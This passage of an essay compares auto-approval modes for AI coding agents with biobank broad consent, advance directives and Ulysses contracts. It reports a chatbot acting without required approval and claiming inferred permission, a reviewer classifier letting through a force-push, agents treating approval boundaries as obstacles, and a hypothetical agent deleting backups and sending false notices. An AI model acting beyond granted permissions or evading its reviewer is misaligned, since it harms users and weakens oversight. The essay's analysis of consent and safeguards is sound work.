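# Can One Advance Authorization Cover an AI Agent's Future Actions? Lessons from Biobank Consent, Advance Directives and Ulysses Contracts

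## What auto-approval is, and what medicine asks of consent

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as editing files, sending messages or spending money. Many agents have a setting that lets them act without asking the user before each step. Companies have different names for this setting, and auto-approval is a convenient general one. A user who switches it on gives permission once for all the actions the agent will take over the next minutes or hours, and nobody can list those actions beforehand.

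Medicine has dealt with permissions of this kind for decades. People donate blood for research that no one has designed yet. They write instructions for the care they want if they can no longer speak for themselves, and some psychiatric patients ask their doctors in advance to override their later refusals of treatment. Doctors, lawyers and ethicists have argued at length about what makes such permissions valid and who should oversee their use, and their answers provide a way to assess auto-approval.

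### Agents, tools and permission prompts

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define AI agents as systems that combine a large language model with ordinary software to call and execute external tools. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text. By itself, it cannot delete a file or send an email. Developers let it do so by connecting it to tools, each of which does one kind of thing, such as reading a file, opening a web page, sending a message, or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system).

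The agent then works in a loop. After the user types a task, the model outputs a request to use a tool, with the details filled in. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model outputs its next request. To repair a broken contact form, an agent might read the page's code, change two lines, run a test, read the error message, change a third line and test again. The loop ends when the model outputs a closing message instead of a request.

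A permission prompt interrupts this loop between the request and its execution. The user sees the action the agent is about to take and allows or refuses it. Some answers also authorize later actions. With Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, a user can allow a tool for the rest of the session. GitHub explains that if the user gives this answer when the agent wants to delete one named file, the agent can also run any other deletion command until the session ends, including one that deletes everything in the folder.

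### Four ways to settle permission

Asking each time is the oldest arrangement, though no product asks about everything. According to the AI company Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, stops in Manual mode to ask before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. OpenAI's agent, Codex, does more without asking. In its "Ask for approval" setting, which *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide, recommends for most tasks, Codex edits files in the current project folder and runs routine commands unprompted, but asks before using the internet or leaving the folder. The operating system enforces that boundary with a sandbox around the agent's commands.

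Users can also set standing rules that allow certain kinds of action, refuse them or require a prompt for them. Claude Code has allow, ask and deny rules. Copilot users can name tools to allow or deny, and a deny rule applies even when the user has allowed everything else. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex users can allow or deny particular internet addresses, and can keep prompts for some categories of request while automatically refusing others. A rule's scope depends on its wording. A Claude Code rule that allows one named test command covers very little, while a rule that allows any command beginning with "python" covers almost anything a computer can do, because the agent can write and run a Python program for any purpose.

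In reviewed auto-approval, a second program answers permission prompts in place of the user. Claude Code's version, auto mode, first applies the user's rules, then allows reading and most edits inside the project folder. A classifier, which is a separate language model, allows or blocks the remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requests without the agent's commentary, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return.

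The other two products divide the work differently. Codex's Auto-review handles only requests that would otherwise have prompted the user, and everything inside the sandbox goes ahead without review. The reviewer can approve low-risk and medium-risk requests, refuses critical ones, and approves a high-risk one only if the user has given enough indication of authorizing it. OpenAI says it uses a separate reviewer because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task, and so to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. In Copilot's Assisted mode, which GitHub (2026) made generally available on October 26, a language model lets clearly safe requests proceed and sends all the others to the user. A person therefore decides on doubtful actions in Copilot, while in Claude Code and Codex a program usually makes the final decision.

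Unchecked auto-approval removes the reviewer too. The setting is called bypassPermissions in Claude Code, Full access in Codex and Allow all in Copilot. Claude Code still stops at a short list of actions and obeys deny rules, but it runs everything else immediately. OpenAI warns that Full access lets the agent edit any file on the computer and run commands with network access, which significantly raises the risk of data loss and leaks. *Manage approvals and permissions*, a guide for VS Code, a code editor in which many people use Copilot, gives a similar warning about file edits, terminal commands and calls to outside tools.

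| How permission is settled | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking each time | Manual | Ask for approval | Manual |
| Standing rules | Allow, ask and deny rules | Allow and deny rules for internet addresses; prompts kept or refused by category | Allowed and denied tools |
| Reviewed auto-approval | Auto mode | Auto-review | Assisted |
| Unchecked auto-approval | bypassPermissions | Full access | Allow all |

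These names are a poor basis for an authorization because companies change them. Codex used to have a "full-auto" command-line option, which many people used in their scripts as the easiest way to run the agent without prompts. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) traces the option's removal over several versions.

A label can also mislead while it is still in use. Michael and Roesner tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode uses, and the agent opened Gmail freely. Both products may have changed since. Still, anyone who drafts or judges an authorization does better to write down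 what the setting lets the agent do than to rely on its label.

### How many people use it

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw. A quarter of interactive sessions started with checks bypassed altogether, and 62% of users had at some time either bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

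Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was changing its default, and they need careful interpretation. The 62% counts both people who once permanently approved a harmless command and people who always work without checks. The 97% may partly reflect how routine most prompts are, since a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic has better evidence that people stop reading. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

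People who turn off approval prompts don't always stop watching the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how software developers work with coding agents, cites usage data in which more experienced *Claude Code* users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

Reviewed auto-approval went from experiment to default within five months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on March 24 as a research preview for one type of subscription, when the agent by default asked before every file change and shell command. All users could choose it from July 10. On August 14 it became the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic defended this step with an experiment in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. On October 22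 the company announced that most other Claude apps would follow the next week on the same plans.

In recent versions of Claude Code, auto mode is the default on every plan, including those for large companies, for sessions that a person runs in a terminal or in VS Code. Manual mode is still the default for organizations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and for automated runs with no person present. Administrators can switch auto mode off. OpenAI has not made Auto-review the default in its desktop app. Users must first enable it in the settings, which only adds it to a menu. GitHub users get Assisted mode only if they select it or their organization has made it the default.

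When Anthropic's engineers examined dangerous actions that the auto-approval classifier had wrongly let through, they found that it had mostly recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. In one case, a user had written "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history of the code. The evidence is thin because the classifier let through only 17% of the 52 real cases in the test set. But the error is familiar in hospitals, where staff can come to treat a patient's signature for one procedure as permission for the next.

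### What makes consent valid

Consent changes what one person may do to another. A surgeon who cuts into a patient without it commits an assault. Because consent makes this much difference, a signature alone is not enough. Bioethicists usually list five elements of valid consent, and consent that lacks any of them is defective.

The person asking for consent has a duty to disclose. A doctor has to explain the procedure, why she proposes it, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives, including doing nothing. Many courts judge the explanation by what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know.

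Consent requires understanding as well as disclosure. A patient can have a full and accurate leaflet and still not know what is going to happen. They must understand the main points, but not the surgeon's technique.

Voluntariness means that the decision is the patient's own. Threats destroy it, and so does manipulation, such as hiding an option or presenting it in a way meant to put people off. Ordinary persuasion and the pressure of being ill do not destroy it.

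Capacity is the ability to understand the information relevant to a decision, see that it applies to oneself, reason about the options and express a choice. It is specific to one decision at one time. A man with early dementia may be able to choose who should look after his affairs but unable to weigh up whether to join a trial of a new drug.

Finally, the patient agrees by some act, such as signing a form, saying yes, or holding out an arm for the needle. Silence does not normally count. The act authorizes only what the doctor described, so a patient who consents to having her appendix removed has not consented to the removal of her gallbladder.

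Ordinarily, all five are present shortly before the procedure, when both people are in the room and the procedure is known. Three medical practices depart from this pattern by obtaining agreement earlier.

A biobank stores blood, tissue and health records that researchers use for many years. UK Biobank, one of the largest, recruited about half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010. When donors sign, most of the studies that will use their samples do not exist yet. A biobank could ask donors for consent before each new study, which is called study-specific consent. Many instead ask once for broad consent, which covers future, unspecified research within stated limits. An ethics committee, which reviews research on people or their samples, oversees that research.

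An advance directive is a set of instructions about medical care for a time when the author can no longer decide. The author can use it to refuse particular treatments, such as a ventilator in a permanent coma, to name a surrogate who will decide for them, or both. It takes effect only when the author loses capacity, and until then the author can change or revoke it.

Ulysses contracts are named after Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and ordered them to ignore him if he begged to be released. In psychiatry they are usually called self-binding directives. A person who has had several episodes of mania, for instance, may write while well that doctors should admit and treat her in the next one even if she then objects.

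### Maya's switch

Maya, an invented user, runs an online shop that sells handmade lamps. She knows her business and can find her way around her website, but she isn't a programmer. On the Thursday evening before her busiest weekend of the year, she asks an agent to make the shop faster and keep it running until Monday. The agent has access to the shop's code, her web hosting account, her email, and the payment card she uses for business expenses. It asks permission to read a file, then to shrink an image, then to run a test. After the eleventh prompt, she switches on auto-approval and goes to bed.

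She expects more of what she has just seen, such as smaller images, tidier code and perhaps a restart. But her agent can also rent a larger server on her card, delete old backups to free up space, or write to two hundred customers to apologize for a delay. She pictured none of these when she turned on auto-approval, though she might be glad of some of them in the morning.

Two of the five elements seem at first to be met, since Maya is a competent adult and she made a choice. It is much less clear what anyone disclosed to her or what she understood. If her agent had started in auto mode, she might never have chosen the setting, and it would also be doubtful whether she had agreed to it, or done so voluntarily.

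Each of the medical practices resembles part of Maya's situation. Like a biobank donor, she has allowed uses that nobody has specified. Like a patient with an advance directive, she will be unable to take part when the decision comes, although she will only be asleep and a phone call could wake her. She may later want something like a Ulysses contract, if she decides that the agent should never spend more than a fixed sum, even if she tells it to at midnight while the site is down.

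Can Maya's one authorization on Thursday count as valid consent to something the agent does on Saturday that nobody foresaw? That depends first on whether anyone can consent to an action that nobody can yet describe. If not, no careful drafting will make her authorization valid. If so, the authorization needs limits, and Maya has to know enough about those limits and what they allow for her agreement to mean something. Someone or something must judge whether each new action falls within the limits, and there has to be a procedure for cases the limits don't settle. She also needs a way to withdraw permission and a date when it expires if she forgets to. The hardest case is when she wants a rule she made on Thursday to override what she says on Saturday.

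## Can anyone consent to actions nobody can yet describe?

Until the 1990s, researchers normally asked people to consent to one study at a time, and research ethics rules assumed this practice. But a biobank may use the same samples in hundreds of projects a year and keep them for decades. Asking every donor again before each project would be expensive, and losing the donors who didn't reply would bias the results. Most biobanks therefore adopted some form of broad consent, and regulators have largely accepted it. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* dates the American rule permitting broad consent in federally supported research to 2018. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis*, a 2026 review of biobanking guidelines, calls broad consent the internationally endorsed default, subject to conditions.

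Philosophers and lawyers have argued for more than twenty years about whether a donor has really consented to a study that nobody had imagined when she signed. Regulators can permit such studies without settling that question.

### The case against

The critics argue that consent is valid only if it is informed, and that to be informed about a study, a donor has to know what the researchers will do and why. When she gives her blood, nobody knows this about future studies. The critics conclude that her signature cannot be valid consent to those studies, however freely she signed.

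The argument that nobody can consent to actions not yet described extends the rule that a patient authorizes only what the doctor described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* includes that rule in its definition of consent. Vilhjálmur Árnason, an Icelandic philosopher who wrote about his country's plan for a national health database, thought that unplanned research cannot be described specifically enough for anyone to consent to it. Hansson (2008) quotes him in *Ethics and biobanks*: "The more general the consent is, the less informed it becomes."

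In *Genes, cells, and biobanks*, Caulfield and Murdoch (2017) cite a review of Canadian law that found broad consent in use everywhere, although it did not seem to meet the law's requirements for information. They say there is no agreement outside the biobanks themselves that broad consent is acceptable. They also describe a 2010 settlement that required the Texas health department to destroy more than five million blood samples from newborn babies after five parents sued over the lack of consent. Because the state had never obtained consent, the case leaves open whether broad consent would have been valid.

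Hofmann (2009), in *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?*, examined the usual reasons for accepting broad consent: the research does a lot of good, the risk is low, biobanks already work this way, and asking once respects people's autonomy. He found all of them flawed, and he was no more satisfied with the usual safeguards of secure data, a right to withdraw and approval by an ethics committee. Of the four reasons, only autonomy concerns the person's own decision. Benefit, low risk and custom are poor evidence of consent, because if they are enough to justify using someone's blood, they justify it whether or not that person has signed anything.

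Yet neither Árnason nor Hofmann thinks that people are powerless to permit future research. Árnason proposed a written authorization based on general information, with regular news about the research and a right to leave at any time. Hofmann (2024), in *From consent to authorization*, develops this into "conditioned authorization", a permission that has to specify five things:

- the legal and moral status of the donated material
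- the possible risks and benefits
- how the material may be linked to other information about the person
- the conditions for starting new research
- what happens if someone breaks the terms

It requires less understanding than informed consent, and it can even specify what the donor does not need to know. Hofmann considers the new name more honest because a broad consent form implies an understanding that the donor lacks.

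Part of this dispute is about the word "consent." Hofmann himself points out that the standard work on the subject, by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, defines informed consent as a kind of authorization. If a conditioned authorization makes it permissible for a researcher to use the blood, it achieves what people want from consent. The critics still deny that a vague description and a signature are enough to make that use permissible. This objection is the useful part of their case for anyone drafting an authorization, and the replies to it differ over what else the donor needs.

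### General information for general risks

Hansson thinks the critics beg the question by assuming that only specific information will do. How much a person needs to know depends on what matters to her choice. If many studies carry essentially the same risks and benefits, a general account tells the donor everything relevant. Hallinan and Friedewald (2015) make a legal version of this argument in *Open consent, biobanking and data protection law*. They suggest that the drafters of the European data-protection regulation demanded very specific information because they had a riskier kind of data processing in mind.

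Hansson's reply works only if the risks are alike. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) argue most fully that they are, in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*. They say informed consent exists to tell people about the relevant risks and benefits and let them accept or refuse. A relevant risk is severe enough, likely enough and connected with the research, so researchers don't have to warn a volunteer that a bus might hit her on the way to the clinic. In ordinary research on people, the relevant risks come mostly from what the researchers do to the participant. In a study of treadmill exercise and muscle mass, she might be injured by the exercise or get an infection from a biopsy. A drug trial would have different risks, so it makes sense to ask her about each study separately.

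A biobank takes a donor's sample once, and later studies pose minimal physical risk to her because researchers use the stored sample. The remaining risks are that someone may leak or steal her personal data, or that her sample may be used in research she finds wrong. Mikkelsen and colleagues argue that the likelihood of these harms depends more on the biobank's governance than on any single study. It matters how much data the staff collect, how they store it, whom they share it with and what they require of the researchers who receive it. Biobanks have a reason to collect as much data as they can, since nobody knows which data will turn out to be useful. Combining several databases raises the risk further. These factors differ little between a study of asthma and a study of kidney disease.

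If so, what the donor most needs to know is how the biobank works, and the staff can tell her that on the day she signs. Asking for her consent to each study would draw her attention away from this. Donors would also get so many requests that they would tire of them or stop thinking about them. With a single consent, the staff have time to sit down with each donor and explain.

This is a strong argument about leaks but a weaker one about research that offends a donor's values, because whether she is offended depends on the study. Mikkelsen and colleagues describe a woman who agrees to cancer research, assuming that it will never involve cloning human tissue. Years later, cloning becomes an important technique in some cancer research, and the biobank hands over her sample because nothing on record tells the staff to refuse. They use this case against tiered consent, but it counts equally against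 broad consent, which they say protects people's values only shallowly. They propose making broad consent "deep". Reviewers would check whether each study falls within what the donors agreed to, and the biobank would write to donors regularly, perhaps once a year, about its work. The consent form would state that consent is valid only as long as the biobank keeps them informed.

Surveys can show whether a study's purpose matters to people, and so whether general information covers everything relevant to their choice, though they can't show whether a consent is valid. *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* surveyed people about donating cells that scientists might use to grow small pieces of brain-like tissue. Only 15% of respondents would give cells to an institution with a broad consent policy, 36% would not, and 37% said it depends. Of those who explained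 what it depended on, the largest group (30%) wanted to know the nature and purpose of the research. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, by contrast, respondents judged a woman's consent sufficiently informed with either broad or specific information, though they rated the specific version a little higher. Hansson's reply may therefore hold for ordinary medical research but fail for research that many people find disturbing.

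### Permission for kinds of action

Manson and O'Neill (2007) argue in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* that consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent is not always better. They treat consent as a waiver. People have claims on one another, such as that a stranger may not touch them, walk into their house or take their things. Someone who consents sets aside one such claim in a controlled way, while her other claims stay in force.

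All consent is broad in the sense that nobody can consent to an action in every detail. *The Scope of Consent*, a philosophical paper, illustrates this with everyday favours. A woman who lends a friend her camera doesn't know what pictures he will take, and if she lends him her car, he doesn't have to call her at every junction. "Bring me five red apples" leaves open which apples to bring, but it isn't a request for green ones or for five million. Similarly, a blood donor can permit research without knowing which research, but that doesn't permit the biobank to sell her data or pass it to the police.

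If consent had to describe every act, then, nobody would ever have consented to anything. But critics can still argue that some unknown facts matter. It makes no difference that a patient who lets a nurse draw blood doesn't know the syringe came from Scotland, but a donor may care a great deal that her cells will help someone clone tissue. The waiver theory does not by itself separate the facts that matter from those that don't. *The Scope of Consent* argues that it isn't enough to ask whether the person would still have agreed if she had known. It gives the case of a woman who sleeps with a man who then pesters her for weeks. She would have refused if she had known, yet she did consent.

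The paper also separates consent from informed consent, the medical doctrine that requires doctors and researchers to provide a lot of specific information. A person can permit things that nobody has described to her. But the waiver theory does not answer the critics' complaint about whether the people seeking her permission told her enough first.

### Letting someone else decide

Mark Sheehan, an Oxford bioethicist, argued in a 2011 article that broad consent can be informed consent. In *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (2019), Sheehan and colleagues call the belief that only specific consent can be valid the "fallacy of specific consent." People routinely limit their own later choices and let others decide for them. A man who asks his sister to choose the restaurant has made a decision, even though he doesn't know what he will eat. Similarly,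 a blood donor decides to let the biobank and its ethics committee choose among future studies. She needs to know who will choose, for what purposes and under which rules.

Unlike Hansson's reply, Sheehan's does not require the later studies to resemble one another. People often let others make decisions for them because the decisions will vary and they can't be there to make each one.

If delegation is a real exercise of autonomy, giving someone more decisions does not always respect her more. Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, make this point against online systems that ask donors about every study. They argue that such systems give people more decisions to make without helping them understand the reasons a person might have for refusing. Maya's eleven prompts had the same flaw, since none of them said that the agent could delete her backups. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating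 models of consent in changing health research environments*, report another argument for allowing broad consent, which is that nobody has to take part in research, so a law against broad consent would be paternalistic towards people who are happy with its terms.

Taylor holds in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that ignorance does not make a decision less autonomous but can still undermine consent, which requires more knowledge than autonomy does. If he is right, a donor might autonomously choose to let a committee decide and still not have consented to what the committee chooses. This gives us reason to doubt that an argument from autonomy can settle whether people can consent to actions nobody can yet describe.

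The best answer to Taylor relies on a distinction that *Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance* (Keren and Lev, 2022) draws between error and "suspending ignorance", in which a person is aware that she doesn't know something and forms no belief about it. Error often undermines consent, but Keren and Lev argue that suspending ignorance does not, and that valid consent therefore takes much less knowledge than the usual account suggests. This seems right for delegation at least. A person who says "you choose" can't complain afterwards merely that she didn't know what the choice would be, but she can complain if she was wrong about who would be choosing or what they could choose from.

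UK Biobank's donors may have a complaint of that kind. *Consent and its discontents* (Barn, 2025) found that the consent forms and leaflets explained health research almost entirely through disease and treatment. UK Biobank has since approved projects by insurance companies, which used the data to train algorithms that predict risk, and by consumer genetics companies such as 23andMe. It also approved research on the genetics of cognitive ability, which contributed to the scores for "intelligence" that some companies now sell to people choosing among embryos. Barn argues that some of these uses broke the terms of the consent and that the consent may not have been valid in the first place. Barn acknowledges that UK Biobank has a legal answer, because it processes the data on grounds other than consent. The moral problem remains. The donors could validly consent without knowing which studies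 would come, but they seem to have had a false idea of the sort of study the biobank would accept, and that kind of mistake invalidates delegation.

### Radical ignorance

Some AI products can change how they work over time, so a person who accepts the terms and conditions cannot know what she is agreeing to for the future. Steinberg (2024), in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, calls this radical ignorance and accepts that it rules out informed consent to certain kinds of AI. But people seem able to consent in other areas of life despite the same ignorance. Steinberg explains this by arguing that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if institutions protect the person's autonomy.

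Surgery may be the clearest example of consent to actions nobody can yet describe. No surgeon can foresee everything she will find, and the patient will be unconscious when she finds it. He can reasonably sign because the state licenses surgeons, the hospital supervises them, and he can go to court if one abuses his trust. His consent would mean much less if he gave it to an unlicensed stranger, even one who explained the operation equally well.

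This supports Sheehan's reply more than it competes with it, because it explains why a person may reasonably leave decisions to someone whose judgment she cannot check. But it also limits the reply to cases where such institutions exist, which is a demanding condition. It is doubtful whether AI agents meet it. A surgeon's duties rest on centuries of custom and law, while the safeguards around Maya's agent are mostly settings that a company designed within the last two years and can change when it likes.

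### What carries over to Maya's agent

Mikkelsen and colleagues rely on the low and uniform risk of biobank research, which an AI agent's actions don't share. A biobank has no further contact with the donor's body after taking the sample, but Maya's agent does something new to her affairs with every action. Reading a page of code risks almost nothing. Renting a larger server costs money, and she could lose the shop if the agent deletes the backups and the site breaks the next day. The risk depends on the particular action, as it does in a clinical trial, and researchers developed study-specific consent for that situation.

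One part of their argument still applies. The agent's next action may vary, but the worst it can do depends on what Maya has given it access to, and she can know that in advance. If it worked on a copy of the website, had no access to her email, and used a card with a low spending limit, a short description would cover nearly everything that could go wrong. Under those limits, Hansson's reply is sound, because no single action could add much to the risk she already knows about. Maya set no such limits, so general information is not enough for the agent she has.

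Some of the agent's actions also can't be undone. This is partly true of biobanks, where, as Barn points out, a donor who withdraws cannot remove her data from studies that have already used it. The problem can be much more serious for Maya, who can switch off auto-approval on Saturday morning but can't recover a backup the agent deleted on Friday night. People can consent to something irreversible, as patients do before an amputation, but those patients know which operation they are agreeing to. The more final an action is, the weaker a general permission is as evidence that the person accepted it.

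According to *The Scope of Consent*, a person's consent can normally release others only from duties they owe to her, although parents can consent on behalf of their young children. Maya can let the agent spend her money and rearrange her website, but she can't waive her customers' claims, for instance that nobody expose their addresses or mislead them about a delivery. If the agent sends two hundred people who ordered lamps a false notice of delay, Maya's authorization does not answer their complaint. At most, it means that the customers were wronged and Maya was not. Biobanks have a smaller version of this problem, because a donor's genes also reveal something about relatives who never signed.

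Other differences are in Maya's favour. A biobank donor typically gains nothing from the studies, as Hansson notes, whereas Maya is the main person who benefits if the shop stays up. Forbidding her to authorize the agent would deny her that benefit, which strengthens the complaint about paternalism. Anyone judging the agent's actions can also measure them against the purpose of her task. But her benefit doesn't amount to consent, any more than the benefits of medical research do. If she would be glad of an action in the morning, that is a reason to think she might have permitted it, but people are often wrong about what someone else would be glad of.

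Maya can also watch what the agent does. Donors who hear from their biobank once a year have little chance to notice a study they dislike, while Maya, when she is awake, can read what the agent has done and correct or stop it within minutes. The agent can also ask her before it acts. Caulfield and Murdoch observe that the main excuse for not asking donors again is expense, and that this excuse gets weaker as technology makes contact cheaper. It was never strong for Maya's agent, which would only have to send one message to one person. If the agent deletes her backups without asking, nobody can claim that asking was impractical, except perhaps if she was asleep.

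The reply about letting others decide holds up best after the change, because it never depended on the risks being small or alike. Maya can validly authorize actions that neither she nor anyone else can describe on Thursday, provided that she understands she is handing over choices and has a fair idea of how far they reach. Her actual consent seems to fall short of this. She expected the agent to keep shrinking images and tidying code. In Keren and Lev's terms that is an error, because she had a definite but false belief about what would follow. Her ignorance would not have invalidated her consent if she had known that the agent could spend money, delete files and write to customers, and had left open which of these it would do.

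She also needs a delegate she has good reason to trust, and here the comparison with friends and committees is weaker. Under unchecked auto-approval, the program that does the work also determines whether the work is allowed. People sometimes delegate this way, as when they give a builder the keys and go on holiday, but the builder owes them duties and has a reputation to lose, and they can sue him. A program has no duties, so Maya's trust in it has to rest on the company that supplies it or on a check that doesn't depend on the agent. Hofmann, who thinks conditioned authorization might suit AI, says the authorization document must specify how responsibilities are divided, because ordinary people cannot be expected to understand how the system reaches its results.

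Suppose the agent does all three things on Saturday. The larger server is the easiest to defend. It serves the purpose Maya gave, the money is hers, and she can cancel it on Monday, so her Thursday authorization covers it if she knew that the agent could use the card. The apology to customers is partly hers to permit, since it goes out in her shop's name, but she can't authorize the agent to tell them something untrue. The backups are hers too, and deleting them might help to keep the site running. But she didn't know that the agent could delete them, she can't get them back, and the agent could have found out whether she minded by asking one question, so her general permission to keep the shop going is not consent to the deletion.

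## Setting the limits of the authorization

If Maya wants to delegate choices that nobody can describe yet, she has to set limits on them. Bioethicists use such limits to distinguish two kinds of one-time permission. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* defines blanket consent as a single permission for any future use of a sample. Broad consent comes with limits and committee review.

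Not everyone uses the words this way. *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*, an American survey, described "blanket consent" to respondents as covering any future project, with a committee reviewing each one. Many bioethicists would call that broad consent. Anyone judging an authorization should therefore look at its limits rather than at what it is called.

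### Permission without limits

*Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model*, a Nigerian study, reports that 12 of 30 biomedical researchers found blanket consent acceptable. One of them said that once Nigerians give, they give. On this view a blood sample is a gift, and the donor has no further say over it. The study objects that researchers may use the sample in ways that conflict with the donor's fundamental values. A donor who doesn't mind how her sample is used loses nothing by signing without conditions, but her signature looks the same as that of a donor who has never thought about it.

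Limits also let other people check whether a use is authorized. If a donor has allowed only cancer research, an ethics committee can turn down a project on criminal behaviour, and she has grounds to complain if it doesn't. If she had given blanket permission, neither could object that the project went beyond it.

The European Data Protection Board, an EU body that promotes consistent application of the Union's data-protection law, does not accept blanket consent to research on personal data. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* quotes the Board's earlier statement that researchers cannot rely on broad consent for unspecified future research of any kind. The Board's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) go into more detail. They are a draft, open for comment until June 25, according to the law firm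 Hogan Lovells (2026).

Under the draft, researchers have to state a purpose more specific than "scientific research". It has to be narrow enough for them to work out which data they need, and for people to understand what they are accepting. Researchers can name a field, such as oncology or criminology, or an expected outcome, such as better treatments from genetic research. A project may then develop in a direction nobody anticipated, as long as it stays within the field and within what donors could reasonably expect. If it doesn't, the researchers have to ask donors again for consent to that project, which the Board calls dynamic consent. They also have to make up for the lack of detail in the original consent with safeguards, such as publishing information about each project or having an independent body review it.

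Hospitals were using blanket consent forms for surgery by the 1950s. *Rogers v. Lumbermens Mutual Casualty Company*, decided by the Louisiana Court of Appeal in 1960, concerned Dolly Rogers, who entered a Shreveport hospital in 1958 to have her appendix removed. She had been seeing the surgeon and his partner for years, mainly because she wanted to have a child. On admission she signed a printed form that authorized whatever treatment and anaesthetics the doctors found necessary "to perform this operation" but did not name the operation. The surgeon removed her appendix, womb, ovaries and fallopian tubes.

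The judges called the form "so ambiguous as to be almost completely worthless" and gave it no weight because it did not identify the operation. The surgeon testified that there had been no emergency and that he had removed the organs as a precaution. The court accepted that he had acted in good faith but still found the two doctors liable. It also pointed out that Rogers's husband had been in the hospital throughout the operation and that nobody had asked him.

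*Blanket Consent Forms* (1993), a law text from the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site, is only slightly less critical of blanket consent. Such a form may protect a doctor against an accusation of battery, but it is worthless as the only record of consent because it lets the doctor decide what is necessary, and the doctor may judge an action sensible that the patient would have refused. Any permission to do "whatever is necessary" has this problem, including unchecked auto-approval of an AI agent's actions.

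### Limits by purpose

A stated purpose can be too broad to limit much. In 1989 some members of the Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon, approached an anthropologist at Arizona State University because diabetes was becoming more common in the tribe. Researchers collected blood from tribe members between 1990 and 1994. According to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (AI/AN means American Indian and Alaska Native), about 400 people signed a form allowing the researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", believing that the research was about diabetes. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* gives lower numbers and says that the tribal council had authorized only diabetes research.

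The researchers did not find the genetic link to diabetes they were looking for. They went on to use the samples in studies of schizophrenia, inbreeding and migration. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of this at a dissertation presentation in 2003, and the tribe sued in 2004. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* reports that the tribe received money and got its samples back under a settlement in April 2010.

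Schizophrenia is a behavioral or medical disorder, so the form's wording covered research on it, and the university's ethics committee had approved that research. But tribe members said nobody had made this clear to them, and that they would have refused because mental illness carried a heavy stigma. The settlement did not decide who was legally right. The Board's test of reasonable expectations gives the better moral answer. People who had asked for help with diabetes, and had heard about nothing else, had agreed only to diabetes research, even though the form allowed more. Even the form's wording did not cover the migration studies.

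A purpose is still a good place to start because it is short, anyone can understand it, and it covers useful actions that nobody has thought of. For example, "Make the shop faster and keep it running until Monday" covers the larger server, which Maya hadn't thought of, but not a new logo.

Limiting an agent to a purpose, such as keeping a website running, doesn't protect the user's backups, because deleting them frees up space and might help to keep the site running. Purpose works better as a limit in biobanks, where researchers do much the same thing with every sample and donors care most about what the research is for. An agent can pursue a single purpose in many ways, and a user is more likely to object to one of those ways than to the purpose.

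### Limits by category

Tiered consent gives people a checklist of choices. *Is it ethical to prevent secondary use of stored biological samples* reports that an American advisory commission recommended offering research participants six. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent* describes a similar proposal for health records, in which patients could close off a few sensitive categories, such as mental health and reproductive health, and researchers would need additional consent to see them. The proposal is technically feasible but has won little support in the United States.

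Refusing a whole category is useful because the refusal holds regardless of the purpose. A donor who refuses research on mental illness doesn't have to argue about whether a particular study of it would help people with diabetes. Someone like Maya can likewise refuse deletions without having to foresee any reason for one.

But real cases don't fall into neat categories. A study of depression among cancer patients, for example, belongs to two. The Board's draft describes a network of university hospitals that chose not to limit consent to particular diseases, because many patients have several at once and many research questions cross specialties. The hospitals instead named a range of medical disciplines, and they ask patients again when they add one. A list also can't include techniques that don't exist yet, which was the problem for the donor who never imagined that cancer research would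 involve cloning.

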